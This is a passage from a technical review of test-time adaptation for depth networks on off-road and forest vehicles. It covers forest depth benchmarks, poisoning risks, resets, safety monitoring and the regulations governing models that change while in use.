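Updating a tenth as often roughly doubled the speed without increasing the error. The simple rule of updating every tenth frame achieved most of this gain, and the learned gate reduced D1-all by only another 0.19 points. Updating only at the start did worse, probably because the street changed later in the video. Ji and colleagues' method runs the same risk once it stops learning.

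The gate's small advantage may not hold in a new place, because Haiyang Wang and colleagues trained the gate on the same KITTI collection that supplied the test video. The gate also receives only the photometric loss, so it can't detect when that loss falls while the depth estimates get worse.

UT3 instead uses the network's uncertainty to decide when to adapt and reset. During training, a second output of the network learns to fill in hidden patches of the image and to predict a variance σ² for each filled-in value. UT3 converts the variance to an entropy, ½ log(2πeσ²), which rises as the network becomes less certain, and sets a threshold from the entropies of validation images in the original domain. When a frame exceeds the threshold, UT3 makes it a keyframe, resets the network to its source weights and fits it to that frame. It then uses the fitted weights until another frame exceeds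 the threshold.

Test-time fitting lowered absolute relative error (AbsRel) from 0.322 to 0.251 at night, from 0.301 to 0.233 in fog and from 0.281 to 0.228 in rain. Upadhyay reports that choosing keyframes by uncertainty reached the best accuracy about 70% faster. But this uncertainty is about filling in missing colours rather than estimating depth, so the software might skip a frame whose depth is badly wrong. For example, the colours of a plain wall are easy to fill in even though its depth is hard to measure.

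Knowles (2020), in *Toward robust deep stereo networks*, trained a stereo network to predict the uncertainty of its own depth estimates. The predicted uncertainty agreed well with the actual errors and helped to detect images from unfamiliar environments and to reduce the effects of domain shift through online adaptation. Predicted uncertainty is a more direct signal than the error in filling in an image, but a network can be confidently wrong in a place unlike its training data.

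### Crafted inputs and resets after every frame

An image altered to cause a mistake affects only its own prediction if the model is frozen, but it can affect predictions for other images if the model adapts. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed that a few crafted images in a batch could change a classifier's predictions for unaltered images. The crafted images can do this through the batch-normalisation statistics, which all images in a batch share, and through the weight updates.

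*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found large accuracy losses in four adaptation methods. The models later recovered, but the paper argues that the temporary loss was enough to cause a safety incident.

Some of these attacks assumed the attacker had unusually good access. Wu and colleagues let the attacker see the current weights and the other images in the batch. Su, Li and colleagues removed both advantages in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) and found adaptation methods more robust than earlier work had suggested, though still vulnerable. They identify promising defences, including ignoring uncertain predictions, averaging weights over time and restoring random weights to their source values. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that changes the answers only on chosen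 inputs, so normal results on other inputs wouldn't rule it out.

These studies tested attacks on classifiers, so they don't show how large the depth errors could be. But in any network that keeps its updated weights, one bad input can affect later predictions. A vehicle's images aren't batched with strangers' images, but other people can alter the scenes its camera films. Ordinary scenes, such as a track full of puddles, can also repeatedly mislead the network.

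Restoring the source weights after every input prevents drift and keeps a harmful update from affecting later frames. Wu and colleagues note that the attack they studied does not affect methods that adapt to single images, because each prediction is independent. For a depth network, the reset has to cover everything that changed, including the pose network, batch-normalisation statistics, any stored frames and the optimiser state. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, leftover momentum would move the restored weights by a total of nine times the length of the last step, even if every new gradient were zero.

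A reset can't correct a misleading loss on the current frame, so the network can still overfit to that frame, and a crafted image can still spoil its own depth map. In the tests by Sójka and colleagues, MEMO, a classifier method that adapts to each image separately, was less accurate than the frozen model on one of five datasets (53.2% versus 54.7%). It also took 508 seconds to process 10,000 small images, compared with 25 seconds for AdaContrast, which adapts continuously.

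## Evidence from off-road vehicles and forests

Almost all the depth tests so far took place on roads or indoors. No published study appears to have updated a depth network's weights on a vehicle driving off-road and measured the effect on depth error. Ji and colleagues ran their method on a mobile robot but don't describe any off-road driving. The benefit of test-time adaptation in a forest is therefore inferred from studies of frozen networks tested among trees, networks trained offline on forest images, and vehicles that learn something other than depth as they drive.

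Even ordinary depth networks have rarely been tested in forests. *M3GA-Wild* (2026), a forest dataset paper, describes depth prediction there as under-explored, especially from the air. *UE5-Forest* (2026) argues that stereo networks for forestry are limited more by a shortage of labelled images than by poor design.

### Why forests are hard to measure

Slopes and unfamiliar objects mainly affect single-camera networks. Slopes break the flat-ground assumption described earlier, and trees have no standard size, so the width of a trunk in the image is a poor guide to its distance. Training data are another problem. *WildCross* (Knights, Reid and colleagues, 2026) points out that KITTI's lidar doesn't cover the top of the image, so networks trained on its depths had no labels where overhanging branches would appear.

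The photometric loss depends on matching pixels between images, so slopes and odd-sized objects don't weaken it. Adaptation could therefore, in principle, correct the errors they cause. Foliage is a bigger problem. According to *FG-Depth* (2023), the loss assumes a still scene, no hidden points and no shiny surfaces. Swaying branches break the first assumption, overlapping twigs the second and wet leaves the third.

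Small movements can cause large depth errors. Suppose a leaf is 10 m ahead and 2 m to one side, and the wind moves it 5 cm sideways between two frames. If the vehicle moves forward 1 m between those frames, the depth that best reconstructs the leaf is 8.2 m or 13 m, depending on the wind's direction. If a slow robot moves only 15 cm, the best depth is 3.8 m for one wind direction, and no depth fits for the other. The mask that Ji and colleagues use for moving objects might miss this, because it checks whether an object's outline is where the camera's motion should have put it, and a swaying treetop keeps nearly the same outline.

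Repeated patterns create false matches. If similar stems stand six pixels apart in the image and the true disparity is 10 pixels, disparities of 4 and 16 pixels will fit almost as well. On the KITTI rig, the true disparity corresponds to a distance of 39 m, and the false ones to 97 m and 24 m. Gradient descent could settle on either false disparity.

Thin branches are difficult because the loss compares patches. At a focal length of 720 pixels, a branch 3 cm thick and 10 m away is about two pixels wide, so every 3 × 3 SSIM patch on the branch also contains background. The background has a different disparity, so the patch doesn't match well even at the branch's true disparity.

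Camera shake makes the pitch errors described earlier more likely. A stereo pair taken at a single instant avoids the problems of shake and moving leaves, but not those of repeated patterns and thin branches.

### Frozen stereo networks among trees

Much of the published work on stereo among trees comes from a New Zealand group developing drones that prune radiata pines. The drones must locate branches to within centimetres from a distance of 1 to 2 m. In *Generalization Evaluation of Deep Stereo Matching Methods for UAV-Based Forestry Applications* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, December 2025), the group tested networks trained only on Scene Flow, a large synthetic dataset. The group ran some of these networks on 5,313 stereo pairs from a forestry drone. The images show branches 3 to 8 cm thick, repetitive foliage and jumps in depth of more than 10 m. The group published a second benchmark in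 *Towards Gold-Standard Depth Estimation for Tree Branches in UAV Forestry* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, January 2026).

Neither study had true depths for the trees, so the researchers judged those depth maps by eye and measured accuracy on standard benchmarks of streets, rooms and other scenes. A good score on streets is weak evidence of accuracy in a very different scene. In the January results, BridgeDepth had the lowest D1-all error on the KITTI 2015 street scenes, at 4.3%, and PSMNet had the highest, at 28.2%. But BridgeDepth's average error on Middlebury, a set of high-resolution indoor images, was 20 pixels, compared with 4.65 for DEFOM-Stereo, which builds on Depth Anything V2.

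The two studies also report very different errors for the network RAFT-Stereo on the ETH3D benchmark, with 98% of pixels wrong in the December paper and 0.9% in the January paper. The 98% figure came from negative disparities, which suggests a mistake in the set-up.

In forest scenes, DEFOM-Stereo produced smooth depth maps that stayed consistent between sunlit and shaded areas. The IGEV++ network preserved finer branches but was noisy in areas with little texture. Lin and colleagues chose DEFOM-Stereo's output as the reference for later work. IGEV++ might suit a vehicle better, because a smooth map can miss a thin branch.

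*Training Deep Stereo Matching Networks on Tree Branch Imagery* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes training ten networks on the output of DEFOM-Stereo. The scores measure agreement with DEFOM-Stereo, so a network that reproduced that model's output, errors included, would score perfectly. The images were also unusually clean. The researchers selected them from hundreds of thousands of frames, partly by rejecting blurred and badly exposed ones, and a moving vehicle can't always discard such frames.

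Speed was a problem even without adaptation. On the drone's computer, a Jetson Orin, the network that agreed best with the reference took 1.4 seconds per full-resolution pair, and RAFT-Stereo took 14 seconds. The fastest, AnyNet, processed seven pairs a second but merged neighbouring branches. If full updates slowed AnyNet as much as they slowed MADNet, it would process about 2.5 pairs a second.

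### Training on streets and training on forests

Another experiment by the same group shows how training for one place can harm depth estimates in another. In *Low-Cost Stereo Vision for Robust 3D Positioning of Thin Radiata Pine Branches* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026), they tuned a PSMNet, already trained on Scene Flow, on KITTI's street scenes for 100 epochs. On images of pine branches, the tuned network gave softer edges and a less stable background than the untuned one. They suggest that it had overfitted to the disparities of streets, which have large, mostly horizontal surfaces, while branches are thin and nearly vertical.

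By the same logic, a network that adapts continuously during the drive to a forest could be worse at measuring branches when it arrives, and MADNet's gains on roads don't rule this out. The evidence is limited because the researchers tuned the network offline with true depths, photographed the branches in a laboratory and judged the results by eye.

The experiment also raises doubts about using classical stereo for pseudo-labels in forests. Semi-global matching produced streaks on thin branches, mixed in background depths and left gaps along the edges. Meng, Hatch and colleagues (2023) likewise report in *TerrainNet* that stereo cameras gave false depths on porous objects and on the ground. The pseudo-labels that worked well for MAD++ on KITTI might therefore be least reliable on the branches a vehicle needs to avoid.

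Training on forest images can help a lot. Knights and colleagues' dataset, WildCross, has 476,000 images from eight walks through two forests near Brisbane, with depths from lidar. Hall, Knights and colleagues (2026) used it in *Cross-Modal Benchmarking for Robotic Perception in Natural Environments* to test a version of Depth Anything V2 already tuned for metric depth on real and synthetic street scenes. The table shows results for the smallest model before and after further training on four kinds of depth label.

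| Labels used for further training | AbsRel | Pixels within 25% of true depth |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.558 | 28.4% |
| Lidar depths | 0.172 | 74.6% |
| Lidar depths filled in by another network | 0.175 | 72.8% |
| The model's own depth maps, rescaled to lidar | 0.350 | 45.7% |
| Depth maps from Depth Anything 3, without lidar | 0.423 | 41.3% |

A larger model didn't help until it had trained on forest images. The largest of the three sizes had the worst AbsRel when frozen (1.478) and the best after training on lidar depths (0.157).

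Fitting a scale and shift to the lidar depths removed only part of the error. The AbsRel was still 0.364 for the small model and 0.334 for the largest, about twice that of the networks trained on lidar, though this comparison is rough because the two sets of scores may come from different frames. Most failures in the everyday scenes that Jiang and colleagues tested were errors of scale, but in these forests the models also got much of the shape wrong, which a change to the weights could in principle correct.

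The last row of the table comes closest to adaptation without labels or lidar. Learning from Depth Anything 3 lowered the small model's error from 0.558 to 0.423. But Depth Anything 3 had an error of 0.380, so a vehicle with enough computing power would do better to run that model directly.

The gains from lidar labels are close to a best case. The training walks contain about 299,000 images, all from the same two forests as the test images, and some of those walks repeated the test trails or followed them in reverse. A vehicle adapting in a new forest would have far less data and, without lidar, no true depths.

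The network also lost some fine detail when trained on lidar depths, such as the separation between leaves. The scores don't reflect this well, because they cover only pixels with a known depth. Training on labels filled in by another network kept the detail with almost no loss of accuracy. A vehicle that updates its depth network from sparse lidar could lose detail in the same way while its measured error falls. Hall and colleagues conclude that, even with the improvements, single-camera depth is not yet reliable enough in forests to replace sensors such as lidar.

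### Vehicles that learn which ground they can cross

Off-road vehicles have used online learning more often to estimate traversability, meaning how easily a vehicle can cross a piece of ground. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-on-the-Drive*, built a system called ALTER that learns from its own lidar. The lidar is precise only within about 30 m, but a vehicle at high speed needs to plan further ahead. ALTER therefore waits until the vehicle has driven closer and uses the new measurements to label an earlier image:

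1. The software combines lidar scans into a 3D map for about five seconds after the camera takes an image.
2. It gives each piece of ground a cost. Anything at least 1 m tall gets 10. Everything else gets 6 − p + s, where p is a measure of flatness and s a measure of slope.
3. It projects these costs onto the earlier image, which labels pixels up to 100 m away.
4. It trains an image network on ten labelled frames for ten seconds, then moves on to the next batch. The network's encoder stays frozen.

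The researchers tested ALTER on four 75-second recordings, two from forests in Pennsylvania and two from dry hills in California. For each recording, ALTER started with a network trained on the other environment, adapted for 45 seconds, and was tested on the remaining 30. The table gives the average overlap with hand-drawn regions of low, medium and high cost for ground more than 10 m away, where 1 is a perfect score.

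| Recording | Lidar alone | ALTER before adapting | ALTER after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Forest 2 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Hills 1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Hills 2 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

On average, ALTER scored 43.4% higher than lidar alone and 164% higher than GANav, a visual network that did not adapt. The gap with GANav overstates the effect of adaptation, because the two networks also differ in design and training data. ALTER scored 61% higher than the same network before adapting, and most of that gain came from the hills. In the forests, adaptation raised the scores by only 8% and 29%, because the network trained on the hills already worked fairly well there.

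ALTER also showed how bad input can harm an adapting network. Eric Chen and colleagues simulated a camera failure lasting 20 to 50 seconds. A simpler version of ALTER kept training on the faulty images, recovered slowly when the camera came back, and scored lower than lidar alone (0.30 versus 0.40 in the forest). The full version, which scored 0.52 in the same test, keeps several sets of output layers for different surroundings. It uses a set only if that set's recent error is low and the current images resemble the ones it was trained on. Otherwise it relies on lidar.

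This selection also helped when the surroundings changed. In the first 15 seconds after a move from forest to hills, the full version scored 0.64 and the simpler one 0.39. After a move from hills to forest, the scores were 0.64 and 0.51. The full version had the advantage of already having a set of layers trained on each kind of terrain.

Later work at Carnegie Mellon University, which also took part in ALTER, used online learning to control a vehicle. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) describes the ground using DINOv2, a foundation model for images, with its weights frozen. As the vehicle drives, the software records its speed, how rough the ride is and the image features of the ground under its tyres. A small statistical model then predicts the roughness of the ground ahead and how uncertain that prediction is. When the memory fills, the software discards examples of the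 most common terrain instead of the oldest examples, which protects against forgetting.

The vehicle can learn only about ground it has driven on, so it can't learn from experience that trees are dangerous. A person therefore marks one tree before the drive, and the software treats similar features as obstacles. It also avoids anything unlike the terrain it has on record.

An all-terrain vehicle drove five laps of an off-road course with each system while a safety driver counted interventions. SALON, which learned online, needed three interventions at a cautious setting and four at a faster one. Velociraptor, which learned offline, also needed four and drove slightly faster than SALON. Three other systems that did not adapt needed between 19 and 23. Online learning therefore matched the best offline system with much less data but did not clearly beat it.

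*Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (2025) extends the idea to dense vegetation, using lidar without cameras.

All these systems adapt their estimates of traversability, not depth. Lidar supplied the distances on the all-terrain vehicles, so a bad update could make grass look too difficult to cross but couldn't change a tree's measured distance from 10 m to 20 m. The learning signal was also more direct than the photometric loss, since ALTER measured the ground as the vehicle approached and SALON recorded the ground's roughness.

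The results show that a vehicle can collect useful labels off-road and learn from them in under a minute. ALTER's labelling method could probably supply depths as well as costs, by labelling distant pixels in an earlier image with the distances that lidar measures later. But a network can distinguish a trail from a tree without knowing the distance to either, so ALTER's scores don't predict how much the depth error would fall.

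### Keeping the weights fixed

A robot can also correct its depth estimates off-road without changing the network. In *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (Marsal, Picard and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot ran a frozen Depth Anything V2. A separate program tracked image points and used motion sensors to estimate their distances. The software then fitted a scale and shift to each depth map, with two additions.

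The first addition smooths the scale and shift over time. Each new pair is 0.8 times the previous pair plus 0.2 times the latest estimate. At ten estimates a second, a bad estimate loses about 90% of its influence within a second, while a bad update to a network's weights may persist much longer. The second addition removes depth-map pixels within five pixels of a sharp edge, where blurring creates false obstacles. In simulation, the two additions together raised a measure of route efficiency from 0.39 to 0.58.

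Removing edges could be risky around thin trees. At a focal length of 720 pixels, a stem 7 cm thick and 5 m away is about ten pixels wide, so the filter could erase it completely.

In nine real runs over three courses, the robot reached its goal every time with the camera, as it did with lidar. Its routes were less efficient with the camera, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.69 for lidar. One reason was slower processing. The robot's computer updated its obstacle map six times a second with the camera and 16 times with lidar, so the robot turned later. Updating the network's weights during a run would add to the load on the same computer.

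The simulated runs were harder. With the same settings for both sensors, the robot reached its goal in 65 of 90 runs with the camera and 58 of 90 with lidar. The camera version had an advantage because the researchers gave it true depths at selected points instead of tracked estimates. High grass still caused many failures. On the longest route through the hardest terrain, the camera version succeeded in one of ten runs and the lidar version in five. Grass has no sharp edges in the depth map, so the edge filter left false points behind the grass that blocked the route. The software also treated the grass itself as an obstacle, an error that better depth estimates wouldn't fix.

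These results look better than Hall and colleagues' conclusion suggests, but the tasks differ. The robot only had to avoid obstacles taller than 30 cm on short courses, which it can do even when its depth estimates for distant objects are off by several metres.

A network can also be trained offline for the terrain. Meng and colleagues trained the network in *TerrainNet* to correct stereo depth, using maps they had built from many lidar scans. The network then ran without lidar as part of a system that drove a vehicle 1.1 km over snow-covered hills.

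RACER, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, developed software for driving different vehicles off-road without GPS or planned routes. According to its manager, Stuart Young, retraining a model for a new environment used to take weeks and now takes a day (DARPA, *RACER's finish line*, 2026). DARPA gives no accuracy figures before and after retraining, and doesn't say whether the retraining includes a depth network. If a day's delay is acceptable, engineers can test the new weights before the vehicle uses them. But the weights stay fixed during the drive, so the model can't adapt if the vehicle moves from open ground into dense forest or if it starts to rain.

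## What safety standards and law require of a model that changes in use

Safety approval usually rests on tests of the model that will run on the vehicle. A vehicle that adapts its network as it drives starts using new weights within a second or so, which leaves no time to test them first, so whoever approves such a network must first decide what to test.

### The tested model and the model in use

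A frozen model's depth map is f(x, θ₀), where x is the current input and θ₀ the source weights. Engineers can test the model on thousands of labelled images, and the results apply to the same weights that the vehicle will carry. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) presents a method of this kind, in which developers verify a trained model before they deploy it.

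With continuous adaptation, the weights after frame t are

θₜ = U(θₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where U stands for the update. The depth map now depends on every input since the vehicle set off. Two vehicles with identical software can reach the same tree by different routes and place it at different distances. Ten kinds of terrain can follow one another in 3.6 million different orders, even before anyone varies the time spent in each.

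Continuous adaptation greatly reduces what a given amount of test data can prove. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a frozen model, 3,000 images from separate places can serve as 3,000 trials, and if none fails, the failure rate is below 0.1%. When a model adapts continuously, all the frames of one drive share a history, so each drive counts as only one trial. Seo and colleagues had 12 test recordings for their main results, a large number for this field. Even if none of the 12 had contained a dangerous error, up to 22% of such drives might still contain one.

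### Why a full reset makes adaptation testable

Per-input fitting changes the weights just as much, but it always starts from the same weights, θ₀, and restores them afterwards. The depth map is f(x, A(θ₀, x)), where A is the whole fitting procedure and x is the input image and everything else the fit uses, such as the second stereo image, the lidar points and the camera calibration. Since θ₀ and A never change, the depth map depends only on x, so engineers can test the fitting procedure and the network together as one fixed function, with the same labelled images they would use for a frozen model.

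Other designs fall between these two cases. The last row but one assumes ten frames a second.

| Design | What a depth map depends on | What one trial has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Current input | One input |
| Per-input fitting, full reset | Current input | One input |
| Fit to the latest 16 frames, full reset | Those 16 frames | A 1.6-second clip |
| Continuous, full reset every 1,000 frames | All frames since the last reset | A 100-second clip |
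| Continuous, no reset | All frames since the start | A whole drive |

A window of several frames therefore makes testing harder but not impossible. Resets at fixed intervals also keep the trial to a known length, whereas a reset triggered by a warning sign may not happen for an hour. The method of Lim and colleagues also keeps running averages of past weights through each reset, so a reset doesn't erase all of the model's history.

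The argument fails if anything else carries over from one input to the next, such as optimiser momentum or batch-normalisation statistics that the software did not restore. It also fails if adaptation involves random choices, because the same image can then give different depth maps. MAD picks the layers to update at random, and low-rank adapters usually start from random values. Software can restore the random-number seed along with the weights, but engineers should still test several seeds in case the chosen one happens to suit the test images.

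Graphics processors add subtler randomness because they may sum the same numbers in a different order each time. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the processor subtracts first. Fifty steps of fitting can magnify such differences. Some software libraries offer slower operations that always use the same order. If the software stops fitting when its time runs out instead of after a set number of steps, the depth map will also depend on how busy the processor is.

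A fixed function can still perform badly. McCraith and colleagues reset the weights after every frame, yet their figures for the long KITTI drives suggest that gross errors became more common. Small changes in the input may also affect an adapted model more than a frozen one. In the earlier example of the post, the result depends on where the fit starts, so a slight change in lighting could change the result by altering the first prediction. Tests should therefore repeat each scene with small changes in brightness and noise, and count the images whose depth estimates fitting makes worse, since a good average can hide them. They should also measure the longest running time on the vehicle's own computer, because an accurate depth map is no use for braking if it arrives after the vehicle has travelled another 35 m.

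### Recording what the network was

After a crash, investigators will want to reproduce the depth map that the vehicle used. If the model is frozen or fitted separately to each input, they need the input and the software version. If the model adapts continuously, they also need the weights it was using when it produced the depth map.

Storing the weights for every frame would take about 1.6 terabytes an hour for a network with 11 million weights running at ten frames a second, since each copy takes up 44 MB at four bytes per weight. Saving the weights once a minute takes only 2.6 GB an hour, and investigators can recompute the weights in between by replaying at most 600 frames. Each snapshot must also include the optimiser state, which for Adam is twice the size of the weights. The replay works only if every operation is deterministic and the log holds the exact images, because compression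 that alters pixels would alter the updates. At KITTI's resolution, uncompressed stereo pairs fill about 100 GB an hour.

Small adapters make this much easier. An adapter the size of CAPA's has 390,000 numbers and takes up 1.6 MB, so even saving a copy for every frame would need only 56 GB an hour.

### Fallbacks, monitors and limits

A vehicle can keep the source weights in memory and return to them if adaptation goes wrong. Running the frozen model alongside the adapting one takes little compute compared with the updates, and a sudden disagreement between their outputs is a useful warning. But the disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. In a new forest the frozen model may be the less accurate one, so the vehicle also needs a response that doesn't depend on either model, such as slowing down or stopping.

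Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the UK's defence science laboratory, provide templates for safety arguments, including one for an autonomous system with a safety monitor and at least one machine-learning component. For a depth network that adapts, the choice of what to monitor is critical, because a monitor that tracks the adaptation loss will show the least sign of a problem when the network is overfitting, as it was in Seo and colleagues' tests with too many updates.

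A monitor catches more dangerous errors when it fails independently of the network. Suppose, as an invented example, that the network makes a dangerous error on one frame in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 of those errors. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, one frame in 100,000 has an undetected dangerous error. If the monitor relies on the same misleading signal as the network and misses half of the errors, this rises to one frame in 2,000.

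Radar, or a lidar beam that the software never uses for fitting, could provide a separate signal. A few withheld points from the same lidar are weaker evidence, as Kim and colleagues found when they used such points to decide when to stop. The software could also wait for a later measurement, as ALTER does for its labels. If the network puts a tree at 60 m and lidar measures it at 10 m after the vehicle has driven 30 m towards it, the first estimate was 20 m too long. At 15 m/s, this check comes two seconds after the estimate, which is soon enough to halt adaptation, but the vehicle has already acted on the wrong distance.

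Engineers can also limit how far the weights may move from their source values. A cap on the size of the change is easy to enforce but hard to interpret, since equally large changes to different layers can have very different effects. Press and colleagues also found that the size of the weights was a poor indicator of collapse. A more direct limit is to update a copy of the network, test it on stored images with known depths, and deploy it only if its error stays below a set level. Testing a hundred images would take about two seconds at the speed of McCraith and colleagues' frozen model. This test can catch forgetting and some kinds of collapse, but it can't show that the copy predicts depth accurately in an environment the vehicle has just entered, such as a forest.

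### When vehicles of one fleet grow apart

A manufacturer with 200 identical vehicles and a frozen model can pool their driving records, because every kilometre tests the same weights. If the model adapts continuously, the vehicles will be running 200 different networks within hours. The pooled accident rate then describes the adaptation procedure on an average route, and a vehicle on an unusual route may be far more dangerous than average. Repairs also get harder, because a correction that works on one set of weights may not work on another.

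Sharing the adapted weights would give the vehicles the same model again, but it would also pass one vehicle's bad update to all the others. It is safer to reset every vehicle at the end of the day, retrain the network offline on what the vehicles recorded, and test the result before releasing it to the whole fleet. Per-input fitting doesn't cause the vehicles' models to diverge, because every vehicle holds the same source weights between frames.

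### Standards for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), published in December 2024, is the main specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It applies to safety-related systems in series-production road vehicles, so it does not cover a purpose-built forest robot. Its topics include measures after deployment, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed* (2025). ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026, so the text may soon change.

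UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. Manufacturers must also define indicators that use field data to show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. For an adapting network, one assumption might be that its error never exceeds the frozen model's by more than a set amount, and the independent monitor would then be part of the evidence. The standard's scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes unstructured environments unless the safety case specifically excludes them. A manufacturer that wants to send a vehicle into a forest therefore needs evidence that it is acceptably safe there, whether or not the network adapts.

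### UN rules on updates and automated driving

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates to cars, goods vehicles and, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, agricultural vehicles. Manufacturers must identify every software version on an approved system and keep a hash for it, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if the software changes. Before an update, they must also check whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021).

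It is unclear whether on-board learning counts as an update. Glama's copy of *UN Regulation No. 156* defines software as digital data and instructions, which would include a network's weights. But it defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", and the execution of an update as installing and activating something that has been downloaded. A network that adjusts its own weights downloads nothing, so on a literal reading, continuous adaptation could fall outside the procedure. It could do so while making the test results out of date, which is the kind of change the procedure is meant to detect.

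A hash check could also fail to detect the change. If the manufacturer checks only the stored file, it will still match after an hour of adaptation, because the changes are in the working copy in memory. A hash of the working copy would differ after the first update. Hashing the working copy is also a simple way to prove that a full reset has worked, since the restored weights would be identical to the approved ones and produce the same hash.

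In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheeler, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The site's list of covered vehicles doesn't include tractors or forestry machines.

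Japan's representative told the forum in March that the new rules depend more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation*, 2026). The parallel global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The January draft set the standard at the level of a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

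That approach leaves more room for adaptation than a fixed test would, because a manufacturer can base its argument on how the vehicle behaves. The manufacturer must also prove its case, which with continuous adaptation means showing that the vehicle stays safe on routes nobody has tried.

UN guidance on AI is more restrictive. A draft resolution before the forum in November 2023 recommended that updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. A single update of a depth network would hardly count as significant, but an hour's worth might. Approval authorities are not well placed to judge when it does, because they lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to a later proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *AI: Proposal to establish an informal working group*. Current rules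 may need review for AI-specific testing and updating, according to the working group's draft reference document (GlobalAutoRegs). The group plans to submit the document in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs).

### What the EU AI Act allows, and where it applies

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The odometry method of Ji and colleagues contains such a feedback loop.

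Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the law, when a high-risk system is substantially modified. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

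Per-input fitting meets this condition fairly easily. The provider can specify the loss, the layers, the step size and the number of steps, and test the complete procedure before approval. With continuous adaptation, the provider can specify the same things but can't list the weights that will result. Because the exception covers changes to performance as well as to the system, a provider would probably have to show that accuracy stays within stated bounds for any permitted sequence of updates. Fixed resets and a tested limit on weight change would make that easier to argue. No court or regulator appears to have settled this question for a depth network.

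For most vehicles, though, neither article applies directly. Annex I of the Act divides EU product laws into two lists. Products covered by the laws in Section A are subject to the full high-risk rules. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B, which includes the approval laws for cars, agricultural and forestry vehicles, and aircraft. When the Commission writes later rules under the Section B laws, it must take the Act's technical requirements into account. These include Article 15 but not Article 43, which is in a different part of the Act.

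The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery, including off-road machines, from Section A to Section B in July 2026. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The list to be carried over includes the technical requirements, among them Article 15, and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It omits Article 43, so the new rules need not include the exception for changes determined in advance. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online text does not yet show the new wording.

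Manufacturers of the products that remain in Section A have until 2 August 2028 to prepare for their high-risk duties, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A depth network that makes a harvester stop for a person would seem to qualify, unlike one that only estimates timber volume.

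Annex III of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machinery control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour. The manufacturer's risk assessment must set the limits of the safety functions, and the machine may not alter its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The manufacturer must also make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions. These duties resemble the limits on network weights and the logs described above, and they apply to the kind of machine most likely to operate on a forest track.

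### Aviation and medical devices

Forestry drones come under aviation law, which has been more cautious. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, wrote its main guidance on machine learning for models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, so continuous adaptation has no established route to EASA approval. Per-input fitting is harder to classify because it keeps the source weights frozen but adjusts the working weights for each input.

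EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the rules to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A drone that prunes trees without human supervision would fall outside both categories.

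US medical device law has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a device together with a set of future changes. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

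In its guidance, the FDA also asks whether changes will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device or differ from place to place. The second question is about fleet divergence. A plan for a vehicle might permit updates to one small adapter, cap the size of the change, require a full reset every 100 seconds, and set the error level on stored images at which adaptation must stop.

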